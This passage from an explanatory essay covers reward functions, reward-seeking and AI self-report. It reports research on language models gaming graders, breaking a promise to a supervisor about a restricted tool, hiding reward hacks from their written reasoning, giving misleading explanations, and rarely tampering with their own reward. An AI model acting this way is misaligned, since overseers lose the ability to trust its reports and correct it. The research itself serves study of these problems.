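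The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It doesn't require anyone to list the irrelevant features in advance, which is useful because nobody would think of them all. But the criteria affect only the training data. The finished reward model still returns a single score, so finding out what it rewards requires testing it like any other reward model.

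## What an agent can report about its own reward, and whether it can justify it

The methods described so far all examine a reward from the outside. If the agent is a language model, researchers can also ask it what its training rewarded. The answer can be informative only if training leaves something in the agent that depends on the reward, and agents differ a lot in what they keep.

### What training leaves behind

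Some agents keep forecasts of reward. Suppose the boat at the fork has learned correct values with a discount factor of 0.9. A program that knows where each move leads can recover the reward for a move by subtracting the value of what comes later:

$$r = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,V(s')$$

In the lagoon, the value is 10 before and after each target, so the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. For going straight at the fork, the reward is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, which is also correct.

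Other agents keep only a policy. REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy gradient methods, adjusts the policy's parameters θ after an action that led to a return of G:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the probability of the action and α sets the size of the step. Suppose θ is a single number and the boat turns into the lagoon with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50% when θ is 0. With α = 0.1, a turn into the lagoon raises θ by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A run to the finish would lower θ by 0.1 × 8.1 × 0.5 = 0.405 and the probability to 40%. Over many races, the increases tend to outweigh the decreases.

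At the end of training, θ might be 5, which makes the boat turn into the lagoon more than 99% of the time. A reward for getting out of the wind could have produced the same value, so θ alone doesn't show whether the reward involved targets or points.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner used this feature of policy gradient methods to argue that trained agents generally don't pursue reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations active at the time are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. Even if the robot later learns that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, Turner sees no particular reason for it to seize the button, because it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button.

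Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training world, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that heads for reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a real case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level learned to run to the right.

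*Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* makes a narrower claim, that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximise its reward function. The coin example is enough to prove this. Whether advanced agents will pursue reward is a separate question, and there are two good reasons to think that some might.

The first is planning. Turner's original argument covered model-free methods, in which the agent doesn't predict the consequences of its actions. A model-based agent predicts them and may search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. A comment in *Why do you think that a model-based approach will outperform a model-free approach?* cites AlphaZero, a program for Go and other board games that looks ahead to finished games and scores them with a fixed rule for wins and losses. Seth Herd, answering *When is reward ever the optimization target*,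 says people plan this way for important decisions. He expects the most dangerous AI systems to pursue reward even more than people do, unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

AlphaZero is a mixed example because, for most of a game, its search stops well before the end and relies on a neural network's estimate of who is winning. Turner accepts that a system pursues reward if most of its power comes from searching directly for reward, but denies that AlphaZero as a whole does this. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much an agent's decisions depend on the actual reward function rather than on learned estimates.

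The second reason is that doing the task does not always earn the most reward during training. When it doesn't, a policy that aims for reward scores better than one that aims for the task, so training should favour it. This requires the agent to encounter such cases and already have some idea of what reward is. Language models have that idea because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo it. *Demand characteristics* compares them to volunteers who guess the purpose of a psychology experiment and change their behaviour to suit it. A model might infer what the grader rewards, and training would then strengthen that kind of reasoning because it earned a high score.

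Turner now acknowledges that he overlooked what language models know before reinforcement learning, and he thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. He points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The result is good evidence about tampering, but an agent can also pursue reward without tampering, by doing whatever it thinks will score well.

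The questions "what did your training reward?" and "what are you trying to do?" can therefore have different correct answers when an agent explains itself. For the agent in the coin game, the first answer is the coin and the second is the right end of the level. Leike and colleagues' idea that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for holds only if the two answers match.

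### Measuring how far a model follows its grader

Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why behaviour alone rarely shows whether a model is pursuing the grader's judgement or the intended goal. The two kinds of model act identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals which one it is pursuing. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

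They therefore change the belief and watch the behaviour. They train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in the Python programming language, while the company's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often the copies write list comprehensions:

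$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, leaders against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, leaders for})$$

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. If the documents only made list comprehensions more memorable, both copies would use them more often and the gap would stay near zero.

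Højmark and colleagues applied this to saved copies from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during reinforcement learning. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, stayed much closer to zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Coding style is harmless, but the same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the job. Beliefs about the grader had a large effect on whether the late copy broke the promise, but little effect on whether the early copy did.

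The researchers checked the measure on models whose behaviour they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. In a short coding test, models trained to flatter one particular authority had their largest gaps in favour of that authority.

This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to its beliefs about its reward, but it doesn't show why. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval to protect some other goal. A commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that tasks resembling schoolwork may instead activate ideas about grading that the model learned from ordinary text. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points, so zero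 is the wrong baseline for a model with no training in hacking.

### Reporting a learned habit

A model can respond to something without being able to describe it, so researchers have tested separately whether models can describe themselves. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples that showed a habit, such as choosing risky gambles over safe ones, but never described it. The models then described their habits with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt revealed them.

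Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a network that produces this effect. Using three of Betley and colleagues' settings, they trained one model to take risks, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer a conversation until the user said a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without the model saying it first. They then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

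They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, instead of retraining the whole network. The smallest adapter can only add multiples of one fixed list of numbers to a layer's output. They also tried adding the same list at the same strength every time, which they call a steering vector. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the habit.

| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
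| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger adapter in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One steering vector, trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A single vector did about as well as the smallest adapter, which suggests that a model may be able to report its behavior accurately without examining how it chooses. The vector pushes the network in the same direction whatever the prompt, so it could make the model more likely both to pick risky gambles and to use the word "risk" when it describes itself.

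The knowledge is also specific to each setting. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and adding one of them produced correct self-descriptions in the other setting only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts. A model's correct description of its attitude to risk is therefore little reason to trust what it reports about its code.

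### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Many rewards are weighted sums of several features, which a one-word answer such as "risky" can't fully describe. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report numerical weights. They invented 100 shoppers who each choose between options of one kind, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differ in five attributes, and each shopper has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. If Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size, he prefers a small flat with high ceilings to a large one with low ceilings, other things being equal.

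GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini were trained on 50 choices by each shopper, or 5,000 in all, but were never given the weights. The models then made new choices, and the researchers used these to estimate which weights the models were using. The estimates matched the intended weights well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where they couldn't look back at their choices, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. They couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because a shopper was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

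In a second step, the models practised reporting. They saw the correct weights for half of the shoppers and had to report the weights for the other half. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

| Model | Before any training | After learning the choices | After practice at reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
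| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation may come from errors in the researchers' estimates, since they inferred five weights from only 50 choices per shopper.

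Practice improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new shoppers, the models had to rely on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. Correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This test is weaker in one respect, because a model can use the same common sense to choose a cereal and to produce a plausible list of weights.

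Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning the choices might also have taught them, as a side effect, to give matching descriptions. The models learned by imitating choices rather than from a reward, so the experiment shows that a model can partly report preferences resembling a reward function, but not that it can report the reward that trained it. An engineer who can observe 50 choices could estimate the weights without asking the model. Self-reports would be more useful where there are too few observations to do this, but they are also harder to check there.

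### Reward hacks that go unmentioned

An agent that can report something when asked may not mention it unprompted. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an engineer might hope to find reward hacks described there. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that models often reveal their plan in this reasoning when a hack takes several steps of planning. They frequently exploit simple hacks without mentioning them, as Chen and colleagues and Turpin and colleagues both found in 2025.

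According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can make a model rely more on hints in a prompt without a proportional rise in how often it admits to using them. Suppose a model relies on hints in 20% of all its answers and admits it in 10% of them all. If training raises these figures to 80% and 15%, the share of answers that rely on a hint without admitting it rises from 10% to 65%, even though the model admits to using hints in slightly more answers than before.

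*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) plausibly suggests that training rewards models for giving reasons that evaluators find good, safe and thorough, so models learn to produce acceptable reasons whether or not these match what happened inside them. The same incentive affects the rationales that judge models give. It is a particular problem for reward hacks, because evaluators may mark a model down if it openly describes a flaw in its tests.

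Penalising models for bad reasoning could teach them to hide it. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider such penalties unsafe for this reason, and suggest training models to describe themselves accurately instead. Turpin and colleagues applied a similar idea to the reasoning itself by training models to mention the cues that influence them.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, measured how often models' written reasoning agrees with their answers. They gave 12 open reasoning models 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law. They also tested each problem with flawed reasoning that pointed to a wrong answer, inserted at the start of the model's own reasoning. A model passes only if its reasoning and answer agree both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changes its reasoning or its answer. The model may depart from its earlier reasoning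 if it identifies the error.

Models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because the reasoning and the answer didn't agree. Failures were most common in mathematics and code. Comparisons within model families suggested that adding reinforcement learning to ordinary fine-tuning can reduce faithfulness, even if accuracy stays the same. The 49.7% figure is probably harsh, because the paper also counts a model as failing if it rejects the flawed step at once and carries on as before. Nothing changed in such cases, but many people would call that good reasoning.

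### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Tests of this kind look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then sees a patient who differs in one or two details and guesses the first model's answer, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

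$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. An explanation that misleads the predictor gives a negative gain.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The cases came from real data, which avoids the unrealistic patients that random edits can create. Five predictors made the guesses. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Larger Qwen 3 models explained themselves better, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models.

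A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a plausible explanation alone, because a stronger model should be at least as good at inventing plausible reasons.

But about 7% of explanations from frontier models, and about 15% from the weakest, were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as all five predictors getting the next case wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation.

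Overall, when the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. The example above fits the suspicion that models hide their social biases, but they seem to have had most trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts.

These results concern yes-or-no decisions, and reducing the predictor's errors by 30% leaves 70% of them. An engineer looking for a reward hack cares more about the worst cases than the average. A model that explains most of its decisions well but conceals one exploit would still score well on this measure.

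### A stated reward as evidence of the intended one

Even a perfect report would only describe the reward. To judge whether the reward is good, an agent has to compare it with something else.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the agent compare its reward function with what the designer probably intended. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never thought of. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows it exactly as written drives into the lava.

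Their method treats Alice's reward function as an observation about her true one. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standard, in the world that she had in mind. If w̃ is the list of weights she wrote, w a candidate for the true weights, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training world, then

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

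P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written, so a candidate gets credit only if her choice was better than the alternatives.

Suppose the training map has a four-step route with three steps over grass, and a six-step route over dirt. Each step costs 1 point. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot either way, and she chooses the dirt route. If she dislikes grass by 2 points per square, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −10. With β = 1, the probability that she chooses dirt is 1/(1 + e^−4), or 98%. If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is 12%. If both possibilities were equally likely before she chose, her choice makes it 89% likely that she dislikes grass.

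Neither route crosses lava, so a true lava weight of −10 predicts Alice's choice exactly as well as a weight of 0 or +10, and the probabilities of these weights don't change. The robot has learned a lot about grass from Alice's reward function but nothing about lava, even though the function gives lava a weight of 0.

This uncertainty helps only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose a path of four steps crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes eight. If the three lava weights are equally likely, their average is 0, so the lava path is worth −4 on average and beats the detour's −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best worst case. The lava path could be worth as little as −4 − 10 = −14, which is worse than −8, so the robot takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the aim as avoiding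 actions whose reward varies a lot between candidates.

In simulations on small maps, the method reduced the share of runs that entered lava. It also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square, although it did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. This made the inference harder, because it had to match behaviour planned on the labels with a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw measurements, and also estimate that reward's uncertainty.

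In another test, two sensors gave the same reading for every square in training but gave different readings later, just as points and winning go together in an ordinary boat race but not in the lagoon. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it headed for a target that both sensors identified.

A robot like this can give a real reason for its detour, namely that the designer never tested lava and would have written the same reward even if they hated lava. But that reason depends on assumptions from outside the reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists them as a designer who roughly solves the design problem and a prior over true rewards. If no reward in the prior is close to what Alice wants, the inference can't find one that is. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids unfamiliar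 lava.

### Felt reward as evidence about values

People sometimes decide that a pleasure wasn't worth having, even though they have no designer to consult about their own rewards. Wentworth and Lorell's *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) proposes that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about a person's values, just as it treats sights and sounds as evidence about the world.

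Their example is a person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. The enjoyment is evidence that escamoles are good. The person then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgust, which is evidence against them. Learning that the dish is healthy improves the person's opinion of it again, this time without any pleasant sensation. Finally, the person remembers that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust would have occurred whether or not escamoles conflicted with the person's values, so it is weaker evidence than it seemed, and the person's opinion of the dish partly recovers from it.

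Statisticians call this explaining away. When one cause fully accounts for an observation, the observation is weaker evidence for other possible causes. As an invented example, suppose the person starts with a 30% suspicion that eating escamoles really goes against their values, and that they would feel disgust 90% of the time if it did and 10% of the time if it didn't. Feeling disgust then raises the suspicion to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. But if the insect aversion alone produces disgust 90% of the time, and a real conflict of values increases that to 95%, feeling disgust raises the suspicion only to 0.285/(0.285 + 0.63), or 31%.

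A reader's reply, *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, raises the case of a sadist who feels good when hurting people but doesn't endorse it and avoids doing it. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the sadist can explain the pleasure away as a built-in response. But a sadist who feels guilty could equally explain the guilt away as the product of a strict upbringing and keep the pleasure as evidence. The arithmetic doesn't determine which signal to discount; that depends on what the person already believes about the source of each.

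In the ant example, a person could check the belief about built-in disgust against biology, but a belief about values is harder to check. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a follow-up by the same two writers, argues that values are "fictional" in that people can have beliefs about them and learn about them, but they don't correspond to a physical thing in the outside world. It also argues that people can learn about values only through reward signals. If so, nobody can check the values independently to find out which signals were misleading.

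### A signal or something worth wanting

Philosophers who apply reinforcement learning to people have run into the same problem. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) points out that reward in the standard theory is both the signal that updates an agent's expectations and what the agent is trying to get. In people, these two roles seem to require different things.

The signal has to be simple. In a standard example, a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which has a reward of 1. If it expected nothing, the error in its forecast is

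$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s) = 1 + 0 - 0 = 1$$

and the mouse comes to expect more when it hears the sound. Innate responses to food, sex and pain fit this role well. But if those signals are what people ultimately want, then science and love are only means of triggering them, and the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produces the signal directly. Most people regard that as a malfunction.

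The opposing view identifies reward with achieving one's deepest goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. This makes reward worth wanting, but someone who isn't born with such goals has to learn them. Learning needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide. An earlier goal could provide it, but then that goal's origin needs explaining too.

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value and which the mind tries to estimate. He compares this to vision, where the pattern of light on the retina is evidence of an object's distance but isn't the distance itself. An agent of this kind has no reason to press the reward button, since doing so would only produce misleading evidence about basic value. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) also argues that neither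 expected value nor intrinsic reward is a complete account of a person's values.

This account fits people better than it fits many trained agents. Each return changed the boat's θ, but the boat had no estimate of anything the return was evidence for. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar distinction between learning, in which behaviour adapts, and learning about something, which requires a representation of it. An agent that only adapts can't discount a misleading reward, because it has no belief that the reward could make less accurate.

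Even an agent that treats reward as evidence depends on the quality of that evidence. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary learning still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average. For example, if an action's basic value is 1 and the signals are 3, −1, 2 and 0, the errors cancel out. But if basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sweetness, the errors don't cancel out. Each sweet the agent eats makes it more confident in the wrong answer, and it can't detect the mistake from the signal.

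### Justifying a reward from the inside

An agent might try to justify its reward function by checking which reward function leads to the best behaviour. To do this, it needs a way to score behaviour, and the only one it has is its reward function. Take two boats with a discount factor of 0.9, one trained with a finishing bonus of 10 and the other with a bonus of 13:

| Reward function used as the judge | Circling in the lagoon | Finishing the race |
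| --- | --- | --- |
| Finish worth 10 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Finish worth 13 | 10 | 10.5 |

Two boats with different reward functions can behave differently, with one circling and the other finishing the race. Each boat behaves better than the other when judged by its own reward function. The best policy for any reward function is by definition the one that scores highest under it, so this comparison can't justify any reward function.

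Adding a second reward function to judge the first leaves the problem unsolved, since someone can ask what justifies the second. De Font-Reaulx's objection to learned goals has the same structure. His own account avoids a regress in explaining motivation, but he doesn't present it as a justification. In his example, Kurt devotes his life to holiness. Kurt's estimates of holiness can fully explain what he does even if there is no such property. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes such estimates accurate as a separate question.

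An agent can still find some faults without outside help. If sweets taste good but reliably lead to stomach ache, and both the taste and the ache produce signals, those signals conflict and the agent can revise its opinion of sweets. Conflicting readings of a target from two sensors give the same kind of warning. But the agent can't detect an error that all its evidence shares. If the agent steering the boat has only ever received information from the points display, it can't discover by reflecting on points that the race was supposed to have a winner.

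Engineers are in a better position than Kurt because an artificial agent has people outside it with purposes of their own. A boat with access to the organisers' purpose could explain that a bonus of 13 is preferable because they want boats to finish, and with a bonus of 10 the best policy never finishes. This answer is better than "it maximized the reward", the one Knoks and Slavkovik complain about. It justifies the reward to anyone who shares the organisers' aim. Someone who thinks the race should not take place would need a different argument, and neither the boat's points nor its values contain one.
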